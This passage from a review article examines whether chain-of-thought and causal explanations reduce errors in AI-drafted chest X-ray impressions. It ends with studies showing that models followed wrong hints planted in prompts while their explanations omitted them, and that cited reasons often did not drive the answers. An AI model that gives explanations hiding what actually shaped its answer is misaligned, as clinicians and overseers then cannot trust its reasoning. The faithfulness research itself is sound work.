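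It is hard to know how reliable the expert scores are. Cho and Choi acknowledge that they had few reviewers and did not analyse how far the reviewers agreed, so a gap of 0.012 may be noise. Agreement matters here because the raters in Phadke and colleagues' study agreed barely better than chance on whether an impression was correct. The evaluation is also somewhat circular, because GPT-4 wrote the reference texts and a GPT model judged how well the systems matched them. A system that gave a different but equally valid reason could lose points.

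Hidden-RAD evaluated only explanations, so even with perfect scoring it could not show whether writing the causes reduces errors in the impression.

### Looking for errors instead

The organisers' next round addresses that question more directly. According to the Hidden-RAD2 website, systems must now predict the doctors' questionnaire answers, including the impression, from the X-ray, and find and correct errors in explanations that a model has written. The predicted answers should be easier to score than an essay, because a system either detects a shifted windpipe or misses it.

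For the correction task, the organisers plant errors in the explanations, such as a false fact or a faulty causal link. According to the Hidden-RAD2 task page, systems must locate each error, name its type, correct it and give a confidence score from 0 to 1 for the whole explanation. The organisers plan to provide about 300 such explanations for training and a test set of about 500 cases, according to the Hidden-RAD2 data page. That page describes the reference explanations from the first round as written by radiologists and does not mention GPT-4's role.

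Planted errors are useful because the organisers know where they are, but they may be easier to find than a model's own errors, which tend to fit the rest of the text. A system that catches a planted "left" in an explanation about the right lung might still approve an explanation that leaves out the shift. These are errors in an explanation, so catching them helps the patient only if the impression is corrected too.

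The results were not yet public on 5 December 2026, because NTCIR publishes the teams' papers at its conference, which was scheduled for 8 to 10 December.

### Arrows that point backwards

*CR3G* (Kumar, 2025) has a model write causes as arrows, such as "pleural effusion → partial collapse", which makes mistakes easier to see than in prose. CR3G fine-tunes LLaVA-Med, a medical model that accepts images, to write chest X-ray reports. The fine-tuned model drafts the findings, lists the causal relationships, gives a reason for each arrow and then explains everything in plain language for the patient.

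Kumar collected 500 chest X-rays, 100 for each of five abnormalities, along with causal annotations that two medical experts checked. On a scale from 1 to 5, these were the average ratings for the correctness of the causal relationships:

| Abnormality | CR3G | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 4.4 | 4.25 |
| Pleural effusion | 4.33 | 3.75 |
| Consolidation (lung filled with fluid or pus) | 3.2 | 5 |
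| Atelectasis (partial or complete collapse) | 3 | 4 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 3.1 | 3.5 |

Kumar summarises the result by saying that CR3G did better on two of the five. Claude, a general-purpose model, did better on the other three and averaged 4.1 to CR3G's 3.6. The ratings for the patient explanations split the same way.

Some of CR3G's arrows point from effect to cause. In one case it wrote that ground-glass opacities (hazy patches on the image) lead to inflammation, but Kumar points out that the inflammation causes the opacities. That arrow was also part of a loop from increased lung markings to ground-glass opacities to inflammation and back to the markings.

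The direction matters because an arrow is a claim about what would change if something else did. If inflammation causes the haze, then treating the inflammation should clear the haze, but an X-ray too poor to show the haze would not change the inflammation. Reversing the arrow would make both predictions wrong.

This mistake also undermines the differential diagnosis. Haze can come from inflammation, fluid or bleeding, and good evidence for one makes the others less likely, because one is enough to explain the haze. If the model treats inflammation as a consequence of the haze, evidence of fluid no longer counts against inflammation, and there is no reason to ask what else could have caused the haze. The impression might read "ground-glass opacities, probably inflammatory" in either case, so someone who read only the impression wouldn't notice the mistake.

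Kumar doesn't flag one backwards arrow that is directly relevant to the opaque chest. CR3G wrote "mediastinal shift → left lung volume loss", meaning that the shift caused the volume loss. Its explanation was that lost volume pulls the mediastinum towards the affected side, which is correct but means the arrow should point the other way.

Kumar may also be too strict in places. For example, Kumar rejects as non-causal an arrow from fluid in the lung tissue to Kerley B lines, which are thin lines near the edge of the lung. But the fluid causes these lines by thickening the walls between small sections of lung. Kumar requires each arrow to connect one finding directly to another, whereas an impression mostly needs arrows from a disease to its signs.

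The experts rated explanations, not impressions, and the paper's main example shows why that matters. CR3G described a large right effusion that had pushed the mediastinum to the left, and it gave the correct mechanism. But the dataset's label for this X-ray was an enlarged heart, and CR3G described the heart as within normal limits even though it had explained the effusion correctly.

### Reasoning before the report

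Other groups train a model to reason before writing the report, so that the reasoning could change the conclusion. In *UR2-MLLM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) train a model to imitate a radiologist who looks again at anything doubtful. The model writes findings, then reasoning, then an impression. When the reasoning contains a hedge such as "may indicate an enlarged heart", the model marks that part of the X-ray with a box and refers back to it before continuing.

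Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open-weight model, was trained in three stages. In Stage 1, it learned to find the regions that radiologists had described with hedged language. In Stage 2, it learned from about 2,000 worked examples of reasoning that included second looks at the image. Stage 3 used reinforcement learning to reward accuracy, coherence, correct format and bounding boxes that matched the text.

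Unlike Hidden-RAD, this study measures errors, though only by comparing the generated report with the radiologist's. A program called CheXbert identifies which of 14 labels, such as pneumonia or effusion, each report mentions. On 3,858 test cases, the two reports agreed on 78.7% of labels, compared with 76.9% for CURV, an earlier reasoning model. The macro-F1 score, which accounts for both missed conditions and false alarms and gives rare conditions the same weight as common ones, was 14.0 out of 100, compared with 5.2 for CURV.

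Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered:

| Version | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 4.75 |
| Stage 1 only | 12.35 |
| Stages 1 and 2, without second looks | 3.87 |
| Stages 1 and 2, with a fixed view of the image | 6.13 |
| Stages 1 and 2 | 13.55 |
| All three stages | 13.96 |

They conclude that the second looks are the most important part of the method. Without them, written reasoning left the model slightly worse than before any training. But most of the improvement came in Stage 1, when the model learned where radiologists are unsure and had not yet seen any examples of reasoning. The two later stages added only 1.6 points. The drop to 3.87 is also suspiciously large. The model's wording deteriorated just as badly, so disabling the second looks may have broken its output in some more basic way.

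The ablations contain another result that Chen and colleagues don't discuss. When they left out the reward for matching boxes to text, which was meant to tie the reasoning to the image, the model missed slightly more conditions, but its precision rose from 18% to 26%. Precision here is the share of reported conditions that also appear in the radiologist's report, averaged over the labels, so by this measure the reward led to more false alarms.

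The reasoning itself scored poorly. GPT-4o rated 50 examples from the final model on a scale from 1 to 5, and the averages were 2.02 for medical plausibility, 2.06 for how well the reasoning supported the impression, and 2.26 for faithfulness. Chen and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean that the claims match the radiologist's report, not that they reflect what determined the model's answer. The version without Stage 3 scored slightly higher on all three measures, although its reports were less accurate.

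Another example is a case that Chen and colleagues present as a success. The final report correctly describes a mildly enlarged heart and mild congestion. In its reasoning, however, the model describes a "small left pleural mass" that looks like a tumour, then writes that the area is not consistent with a tumour, and then that it raises concern for lung cancer. The radiologist's report mentions no mass, and the model's report is correct because it leaves out this part of the reasoning.

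Chen and colleagues' example of failure is closer to the kind of error that advocates of causal reasoning hope to prevent. The patient had scarred lungs with added fluid, and the radiologist thought the outline of the heart was normal. The model diagnosed heart failure and reported an enlarged heart and a moderate effusion that the radiologist had not seen. Chen and colleagues describe this as over-committing to a familiar disease. The model made the error even though it reasoned step by step and checked the heart a second time. No radiologist assessed the reports or the reasoning in this study.

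*HERO* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses reasoning that doesn't match the conclusion. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model gets one score for its whole output, so bad reasoning can be rewarded when the diagnosis is correct. HERO scores the reasoning and the diagnosis separately and adds a reward when they agree. For example, if the model diagnoses an effusion, the effusion should also be affirmed in its reasoning and in the radiologist's report.

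HERO scored 0.773 on this kind of agreement, against about 0.65 for strong comparison models. Zhao and colleagues call it "rationale faithfulness", but the score depends partly on whether the diagnosis is right, and they reward the same quantity during training. It also doesn't test whether different reasoning would have led to a different diagnosis. The improvement in errors was small. HERO reached a micro-F1 of 0.574 (a similar balance of misses and false alarms, but with more weight on common conditions), while LLaVA-Rad, a radiology model without this training, reached 0.553. HERO's final answer is also a list of disease labels, not a written impression, so it can't show whether the model would hedge properly or mention a possible obstruction.

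*Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that must draw a box around each region of the X-ray and describe it before combining the descriptions into a report. The paper's assertion that this ensures every diagnostic claim rests on visual evidence is too strong, because a model can draw a box around the correct lung and still misdescribe what is in it.

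The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) makes more cautious claims. It describes a model that drafts reports from images, earlier scans and clinical context, and tools that try to explain the model's answer by using its internal activity to show which parts of the image influenced it. The tools don't try to explain the patient's disease, and the report describes them as exploratory and not yet validated.

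The fairest test of reasoning before the report is to train the same model with and without it. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this with Qwen3-VL, a general model, and RadVLM, a model for chest X-rays. Reinforcement learning improved both models' reports, but writing out their reasoning first did not. The versions that reasoned first generally scored slightly lower than those that answered directly, and at best roughly tied with them, in RadVLM's reports after reinforcement learning. The comparison scored the reports, not the explanations, and tested chains of thought in general rather than causal reasoning in particular. A model trained to work out what caused each finding might do better, but none of these studies compared such a model with an otherwise identical one that lacked this training.

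## Does reasoning before answering reduce clinical errors?

RadVLM and Qwen3-VL didn't produce better X-ray reports when they wrote out their reasoning first, but that result comes from one study of two models. In 2025, two much larger studies compared language models with and without a chain of thought on medical text. In one, a chain of thought reduced errors in 86.4% of comparisons, while in the other it made 86.3% of the models worse.

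### Two large studies that disagree

*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim et al., 2025) tested 11 models, seven general-purpose and four specialised in medicine, on the seven tasks of a benchmark called Med-HALT. Three tasks test reasoning. In these, the model has to judge whether a randomly suggested answer to a medical question is correct, choose "none of the above" when the correct option is missing, or notice that a question is nonsense. The other four test memory, for example by giving the model the title of a medical article and asking for its web address.

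The researchers added "Let's think step by step" to each question to get a chain of thought. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 87.6% to more than 97%, so its error rate fell by more than three quarters.

Kim and colleagues count any output as a hallucination if it is factually wrong, illogical or unsupported by clinical evidence in a way that could change a clinical decision. By this definition, a wrong answer to an exam question is a hallucination even if the model invented nothing about a patient. Their result therefore mostly means that models answer more of these questions correctly when they reason first.

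The physicians who audited the remaining hallucinations traced 64% to 72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or time rather than gaps in knowledge. This finding best supports the case for causal reasoning, but the share can rise without the model making more of these mistakes. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes, 40 of them about causes or time. If a chain of thought removes 40 of the other 60 and none of those 40, the share rises from 40% to 67% (40 of 60). The figure also combines errors about causes with errors about time. The paper describes physicians marking up models' answers about 20 published hospital cases, and one of the three tasks was to put events in chronological order. If the 64% to 72% comes from those answers, the choice of tasks would have produced many of the errors about time.

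Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, tested 95 models on 87 tasks in nine languages. The texts came from health records, case reports and online consultations. In some tasks the model had to make a diagnosis, and in others it had to pick out items from a note, assign standard codes or write a summary. Every model did every task twice, first with instructions to return only the answer and then with instructions to reason step by step before answering.

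With the second prompt, 82 of the 95 models did worse. GPT-4o fell from 44.2 to 40.7 on a scale from 0 to 100, DeepSeek-R1 from 44.2 to 42.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 44.8 to 43.3. Of the 13 models that improved, only three gained a point or more. Wu and colleagues repeated the test on four models with four other wordings of the prompts, and the scores moved in the same direction.

### How both results can hold

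The simplest explanation is that the tasks are different. Reasoning helps a model detect a missing option or a nonsensical question because it can check for problems before answering. If a note lists warfarin among the patient's current drugs and the task is to list those drugs, the model only has to find the word and copy it. Reasoning adds little here and gives the model more chances to depart from the note.

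The scoring differs too. Answers to Med-HALT's reasoning tasks are either right or wrong. Wu and colleagues scored classification in much the same way, but for event extraction they required the model to recover each event with all of its attributes. For summaries and answers to open questions, they used ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a text shares with a reference text. "Collapse of the right lung" and "complete right-sided volume loss", for example, share only one whole word. A model that has just written a paragraph of reasoning may phrase its conclusion differently from the reference and lose points without making a medical error. This matters here because summarising is probably the closest of their tasks to writing an impression.

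Some models may also have lost points for formatting their answers incorrectly. For one analysis, Wu and colleagues kept only models that gave a valid answer more than 90% of the time when asked to reason, so others presumably fell short.

Capability explains part of the difference. The models that scored lowest without a chain of thought tended to lose the most with one, and Wu and colleagues included models with as few as about a billion parameters. They report a nearly linear relationship between capability and loss (R² = 0.973), but this is apparently across groups of models, and grouping hides a lot of variation. Within the strongest fifth, the losses ranged from 0.4 to 6.6 points. Since even the best models scored lower with a chain of thought, weak models can't account for the whole result.

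Another problem is that many of the 95 were reasoning models. Telling such a model to return only the answer doesn't necessarily stop it from reasoning first. For these models, the comparison may be between reasoning once and reasoning twice.

The Qwen3 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, allow a better comparison because users can switch their built-in reasoning on or off. Wu and colleagues tested several of them both ways. These are the scores for five, some of them worked out from the changes that the paper reports:

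| Model | Reasoning off, "answer only" | Reasoning off, "step by step" | Reasoning on, "answer only" | Reasoning on, "step by step" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.9 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 36.8 | 34.6 | 40.2 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 36.2 | 36.9 | 40.9 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.3 | 32.8 | 41.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.2 | 38.0 | 41.6 | 40.1 |

Built-in reasoning helped on the same 87 tasks where asking for a chain of thought usually hurt. When told to return only the answer, all five models scored 1.7 to 6.1 points higher with their reasoning switched on. Wu and colleagues don't mention this in their conclusion, but it changes what their study means. The problem may be asking a model to write out steps on request, which it may do badly or in a way that disrupts its answer, rather than reasoning itself. However, the five models all belong to one family, and the gain for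 the 32-billion-parameter model was small.

An impression involves both kinds of task. The model has to copy "right" and "left" accurately from the findings, which is extraction, and then decide whether the shift points to a collapse or an effusion, which is more like an exam question. Together, the two studies suggest that a chain of thought would help more with the decision than with the copying. If so, it may not fix most errors, because copying errors were the most common kind in the thrombectomy impressions.

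### When the chain of thought drifts

Wu and colleagues also sorted the answers from four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, into ten groups by the number of words in the chain. For each group, they compared the model's score with its score when it answered the same questions directly. Scores fell further below those of the direct answers as the chains got longer. For GPT-4o, the gap grew from roughly 5 to 15 percentage points.

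Both scores come from the same questions, so harder questions alone probably don't explain why long chains did worse. But nobody controlled the length of the chains, and a model might write more because it has already misread the note and is reconciling its details. In that case, limiting the length wouldn't help. To test this, researchers would have to randomly assign short and long chains to the same questions.

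Chains that stayed close to the record did better. The researchers used a program to list the medical concepts in each record and in each chain, then calculated two measures:

- **Coverage** is the share of the record's concepts that the chain mentions.
- **Overlap** is the number of concepts found in both texts, divided by the number found in either.

As either measure rose, scores improved and the loss from using a chain of thought shrank. Wu and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought can be reliable only if its reasoning stays tied to the concepts in the record. The error in the effusion draft, for example, is that it leaves out the shift.

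Overlap is a poor target for causal reasoning. A causal explanation has to include things that aren't in the findings, since the cause usually hasn't been observed yet. Suppose the findings on the opaque chest contain two concepts, opacification and mediastinal shift. A chain that mentions both, then considers an effusion, a collapse and an obstructing tumour, has full coverage but only 40% overlap, because two of its five concepts are in the findings. A chain that only repeats the findings scores 100% on both measures. Coverage seems better for checking an impression, because it penalises a chain for leaving out the shift but not for mentioning a tumour.

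The researchers also had OpenAI's o3 look for errors in the reasoning chains that four models wrote when using US hospital records to predict death or make a diagnosis. It found hallucinations in 7.7% of GPT-4o's chains and in 23.1% to 27.5% of those from Qwen2.5-72B, Llama 3.3 70B and Me-LLaMA-70B, a medical model. Me-LLaMA also left out important facts in 87.8% of its chains, compared with 3% or less for the others. In the sample that a clinical expert checked, nearly all the errors o3 had flagged were real, but that doesn't show how many errors o3 missed.

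The expert highlighted cases in which a chain treated a past condition as a current one. Many of the errors that Kim and colleagues' physicians found were also mistakes about time. In an impression, such a mistake could lead a model to diagnose a current effusion from the note "previous effusion, drained last year".

### Reasoning models against physicians

On harder diagnostic problems, some reasoning models now do better than doctors working from the same text. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) compared OpenAI's o1-preview and o1 with hundreds of physicians across six experiments. The most realistic experiment used the records of 76 patients from a Boston emergency department. At three points in each patient's visit, o1 and two attending physicians wrote differential diagnoses from the record up to that point. Two other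 physicians scored the lists without being told who had written them, and could hardly ever tell.

| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| First assessment by a physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The percentages show how often the list included the right diagnosis or something very close to it. The model's lead was largest at triage, when the record contained the least information. The test used records that nobody had cleaned up, so the common objection that models only do well on polished exam cases applies less here. But the task involved only text, and a model that reads a radiologist's findings well may still misread the image.

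The study can't show whether reasoning produced the advantage, because it compared o1 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, not with a version of o1 that had its reasoning switched off. OpenAI trained o1 to reason, but o1 may also differ from the older models in other ways. The gains over the older models were also uneven. On 70 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, o1-preview gave the right or a very close diagnosis in 88.6% and GPT-4 in 72.9%. On six cases that have never been public, which rules out memorised answers, the median scores were 97% for o1-preview and 92% for GPT-4, a difference that was not statistically significant.

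In another of the experiments, a model's excellent written reasoning did not come with a matching gain in safety. Physicians rated o1-preview's written reasoning on 20 teaching cases, each presented in four stages. It received a perfect score for 78 of 80 responses, compared with 47 of 80 for GPT-4 and 28 of 80 for attending physicians. The researchers then checked what share of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss appeared in the first differential. The median for o1-preview was 92%, not significantly higher than for GPT-4, the attending physicians or the residents. This comparison included only 18 cases, so it could easily have missed a modest improvement. Still, anyone judging by the written reasoning would have expected a much bigger difference in the diagnoses caught.

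### Does a good explanation rule out pattern matching?

In a larger study, *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the records of inpatients at a large public hospital in Johannesburg, including scans, radiology reports and laboratory results. The models, all from late 2025 or earlier, included GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Grok 4.1. Panels of two specialists reviewed 300 cases and agreed on a diagnosis for each. A jury of three language models then scored the ten models' answers and the diagnoses doctors had recorded on the ward against the panels' diagnoses.

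All ten models scored higher on average than the ward. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-5.1 averaged 3.36 for diagnosis and the ward averaged 2.72. The lowest-scoring model, Claude 4.1 Opus, averaged 2.91. The researchers chose 161 of the 300 cases because the models and the ward disagreed on them, but the ward also came last on the cases chosen mostly at random.

The study also accidentally tested how much the models depended on a radiologist's words. The researchers first supplied the scans with radiology reports that were images too blurry to read. When they noticed and reran the cases with legible reports, most models' scores rose, by about 6% on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 2.90 to 3.28 on a combined score, while Claude 4.1 Opus didn't change. Part of the models' apparent skill at diagnosing from scans therefore came from a human interpretation of them.

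Bassett and colleagues also ask whether the models reason clinically or just match patterns. Every model had to justify its diagnosis, and the jury scored the justification separately. The diagnosis and justification scores were closely correlated (rank correlation 0.85) and never differed by three points or more. The researchers say this "rules out superficial pattern-matching diagnosis".

A correlation between diagnosis scores and reasoning scores does not show that reasoning reduces errors. A model could diagnose a chest X-ray with one opaque side purely from familiar wording, and only then justify its answer. If it happened to write "collapse", it could add the textbook reason, that the mediastinum has moved towards the white side, and both the diagnosis and the reasoning might score 5. If it wrote "effusion", it would defend that instead, and both might score 1. Over many cases, the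 two scores would correlate almost perfectly, even though the reasoning had not influenced any of the diagnoses.

The jury's method makes a high correlation even less surprising. Bassett and colleagues write that an explanation had to refer to the relevant patient data and closely match the panel's reasoning to score well. But according to their description of the methods, the jury saw only the model's output and the reference diagnoses, not the patient's record or the panel's reasoning. A juror therefore couldn't check whether the mediastinum really moved to the right. It could mostly check whether the explanation was coherent and led to the reference diagnosis, so a wrong diagnosis would almost automatically lower the reasoning score.

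The specialist panels had read the records and scored one model answer for each of the 300 cases. A correlation calculated from their scores alone would avoid the second problem but not the first, because specialists can't tell whether a sound justification came before or after the answer. Researchers would need to alter the reasoning and see whether the diagnosis changed, as they do in ablation tests of reasoning steps.

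The study also can't show whether reasoning improved the diagnoses. GPT-5.1 did best and was the only model the researchers explicitly set to a high level of reasoning, but they didn't run it at a lower level for comparison.

### The same model with and without a procedure

Microsoft's MAI-DxO, an "orchestrator" program that directs a language model through a procedure, comes closer to such a comparison. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), it simulates a panel of clinical experts working on a case together. The system asks questions and orders tests one at a time, rather than receiving all the findings at the start, and revises its hypotheses as the answers come in.

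The original paper, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), reports that the procedure raised the accuracy of off-the-shelf models from several companies by an average of 11 percentage points. The paper compares the same models with and without the procedure, which neither Brodeur and colleagues nor Bassett and colleagues did, so the result is good evidence that a structured procedure can improve a model's diagnoses.

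In the first version, MAI-DxO solved up to 85.5% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while 21 physicians averaged 20%, according to Space Daily's *Microsoft’s experimental AI diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, correctly solved up to 85.5%* (2026). *Science* published a peer-reviewed study of the system on 22 October 2026. Begeek's *DxO* (2026), from a French technology site, gives 83% for the system and 36% for generalist physicians. The system's best score is similar in both accounts, but the physicians' score is nearly twice as high in the second, so the gap seems to depend a lot on how researchers test the doctors.

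Begeek adds that the results depend heavily on the underlying model and that the procedure helped less in emergencies. The physician Yusuf Yeşil similarly writes in *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases* (2026) that most of the system's performance still comes from the underlying models. Microsoft's researchers tested their own system on simulated cases. The company plans a hospital trial with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

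The average gain of 11 points is hard to apply to impressions. MAI-DxO can do better by asking a better question or ordering a more useful test, which gives it more information. A model that drafts an impression can't do this, because the findings are already complete when it starts. The procedure also changes many things at once, so the average doesn't separate the effect of considering rival diagnoses from the effect of giving the model more time and text to work with.

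### A chain of thought need not be causal

None of these studies was designed to test causal reasoning. A chain of thought can consist of restating the question, eliminating options or recalling a guideline, and a model asked to list the drugs in a note has no causes to reason about.

At most, Kim and colleagues' result makes it more plausible that some kind of reasoning would help with difficult conclusions, and Wu and colleagues' result suggests that extra text can do harm. Neither shows that causal explanations prevent or cause errors.

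Chain-of-medical-thought, a method Kim and colleagues describe in their review of earlier work, is closer to the subject. It breaks the writing of a radiology report into a series of questions about the type of image, the organs, their size, the abnormalities and finally the overall impression. Its developers reported 38% fewer "catastrophic" hallucinations than with ordinary report generation, according to an automatic score for invented and omitted diseases. But the questions mostly organize the description. They don't cover what produced each finding or what the image would have shown if the leading diagnosis were wrong.

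### The missing experiment

A direct test would give one model the same findings several times and change only what it writes before the impression:

1. Nothing. The model writes the impression straight away.
2. A free chain of thought, with no instructions about its content.
3. A causal explanation. For each important finding, the model names the condition that best explains it and the mechanism, and says what the findings would have been under the leading alternative.
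4. A text as long as the causal explanation but without any causes, such as a restatement of the findings region by region.

The fourth version is needed because each word a model writes gives it more computation before it answers. If drafts written after causal reasoning beat immediate drafts but not drafts written after a restatement, the causal reasoning has added nothing. The researchers should also use a model whose built-in reasoning they can switch off, or the first version will still include reasoning.

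Before scoring, someone would have to remove everything except the impression. Otherwise, raters could tell which version they were reading, and a persuasive explanation might make a wrong impression look right. The raters would have the images and the results of later tests, such as biopsy or bronchoscopy. They would count errors by type and severity instead of choosing the version they prefer. Counting by type matters because a causal explanation could prevent a wrong diagnosis in one draft and introduce an invented finding in another, and an overall score would not show either.

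Using the same findings for every version also reduces the number of cases needed. With separate groups, detecting a fall in dangerous errors from 1% to 0.5% takes 4,700 cases per group. If each case instead had both an immediate and a causal draft, and the causal explanation removed six dangerous errors per 1,000 cases and added one, about 2,200 cases would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

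The researchers would need far fewer cases if they deliberately chose difficult ones. If 20% of immediate drafts contained errors, and causal explanations fixed 12 drafts in every 100 and spoiled two, about 110 cases would be enough. These could include rare diseases, patients with several conditions, and pairs of cases that differ only in one decisive detail, such as the direction of the shift. Such a study would show whether causal explanations help where their advocates expect them to, but the researchers would still need a large sample of routine cases to measure how much the explanations improve everyday reports.

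No published study appears to have run this experiment. The UR2-MLLM study relied on an automatic labeller, and the RadVLM comparison didn't require causal explanations. *OncoCoT* (Yang, Li and colleagues) introduces a dataset of reasoning chains for cancer decisions that follow events through time and link them by cause. Developers could use data like this to train a model for the third version of the experiment. This would make the test fairer, because a model that has rarely seen good causal explanations may write poor ones when prompted for them.

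## Does the written explanation show how the model reached its answer?

If a draft cites a shifted mediastinum as evidence of a collapsed lung, a radiologist can check the X-ray for the shift, regardless of how the model reached its answer. But to judge how far to trust the model with the next patient, the radiologist needs an explanation that reflects what drove the answer. If the model actually relied on the referral form, it may do much worse when the form suggests no disease or the wrong one.

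Grading an explanation can't show whether it reflects how the model reached its answer, which was the problem with Bassett and colleagues' matching scores. Researchers usually test this by either adding a misleading hint and checking whether the explanation mentions it, or removing something the explanation cites, which is called an ablation test.

### Influences that explanations leave out

The hint test dates from 2023, when Turpin and colleagues biased questions towards a particular answer, for example by attributing that answer to an expert. Models often gave that answer and explained it without mentioning the bias. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

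Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions, mostly on general academic subjects. When a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in anywhere from 39.7% of cases (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Young notes that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, though omissions remained however the cases were counted.

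A clinician who sees only a model's final answer will usually not learn about the hint. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress what they have recognised. Another possible explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most details.

### Three commercial models and a hint

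Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, ran both kinds of test on medical questions. They gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 questions from MedQA, the set of exam questions that Bedi and colleagues also used. For the hint test, they added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" and asked for two to four sentences of reasoning with the answer. These are the results when the hint was wrong:

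| Model | Correct without a hint | Correct with the wrong hint | Followed the wrong hint | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

Claude followed the wrong hint about 80% of the time, whether or not it mentioned the hint. When the hint was correct, none of the models, including Claude, mentioned it.

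The researchers searched for set phrases such as "based on the hint", so they may have missed subtler acknowledgements, and the four-sentence limit left little room to mention the hint. It also isn't very surprising that a model follows a flat statement about which answer is correct. A medical argument for option B that omits the hint that made the model choose B is harder to excuse.

Not every cue influenced the models' answers. In another test, the researchers put the correct answer at B in three worked examples and then asked a question whose correct answer was not B. The models chose B only 1% or 2% of the time, so there was no influence for their explanations to acknowledge.

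### What the physicians and laypeople rated

The same study asked five physicians and ten laypeople to rate the models' answers to 30 health questions from a Reddit forum. The raters didn't know which model had written which answer. These are some of the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Model | Accuracy (physicians) | Completeness (physicians) | Potential harm (physicians) | Actionability (laypeople) | Ease of understanding (laypeople) |
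|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 4.03 | 4.19 | 1.69 | 4.36 | 3.83 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 3.65 | 3.24 | 2.03 | 3.87 | 4.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.49 | 2.98 | 2.04 | 3.65 | 4.20 |

Afolabi and colleagues are only partly right to conclude that physicians distinguished between the models while laypeople found them comparably good. When laypeople judged how clearly an answer told them what to do, they ranked the models in the same order as physicians did, and the gap between best and worst was larger than the physicians' gap for accuracy. They reversed the order when judging how easy the answers were to understand. For ChatGPT, the answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to follow.

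The physicians' ratings are closer to a measure of plausibility than of faithfulness, although the paper presents them as assessments of faithfulness. Physicians rated ChatGPT highest, but its explanations never mentioned the hints that changed its exam answers, while Claude's mentioned them about half the time.

### Removing what the model cites

For their ablation test, Afolabi and colleagues had each model list up to five reasoning steps and support each step with an exact quotation from the question. They blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed for 10% of steps with ChatGPT, 12% with Claude and 11% with Gemini.

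Removing steps did more harm than good in all three models, and their accuracy fell by two to eight percentage points. The paper reports that removals improved answers more often than they harmed them, but it compares percentages of very different totals. When ChatGPT's original answer was wrong, 31% of removals corrected it, and when the answer was correct, only 5% spoiled it. But ChatGPT had 92 correct answers and only eight wrong ones. Weighting each question equally, the removals spoiled the equivalent of 4.6 answers (5% of 92) and corrected 2.5 (31% of eight). The same calculation gives 9.5 spoiled and 2.0 corrected for Claude, and 8.0 spoiled and 2.4 corrected for Gemini.

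*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* describes a similar test on six models and 150 MedQA questions. The models were GPT-4o-mini, GLM-4.7-Flash, MiniMax-M2.5, MedGemma-27B, OpenBioLLM-8B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Each model answered a question and named the clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then deleted each concept from the question in turn and asked again. They define a Causal Faithfulness Score (CFS):

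CFS = |{c in C : A(q without c) ≠ A(q)}| ÷ |C|

The score is the share of cited concepts whose removal changes the model's answer. C is the set of cited concepts, A(q) is the model's answer to the full question, and A(q without c) is its answer after the researchers delete concept c.

In the paper's worked example, a newborn girl has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single great vessel leaving the heart. The mother took lithium early in the pregnancy and has a history of alcohol use disorder. The question asks what further evaluation of the baby would show. GPT-4o-mini chose a low level of parathyroid hormone, which fits DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder that can cause all of these defects. It cited five concepts:

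| Concept removed | Did the answer change? |
|---|---|
| Abnormal facial features | No |
| Heart defects | Yes |
| The mother's substance use | No |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Yes |
| Underactive parathyroid glands | Yes |

Three of the five removals changed the answer, so the score is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.60. The researchers call the other two concepts "post-hoc rationalisations", meaning reasons the model supplied after reaching its answer.

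Across all models and questions, only 23.3% of the cited concepts changed the answer when removed. The average score was 0.212 for correct answers and 0.398 for incorrect ones. If a low score means that the stated reasons were made up, then most of them were, and more often for correct answers than for incorrect ones.

### A sound reasoner can score zero

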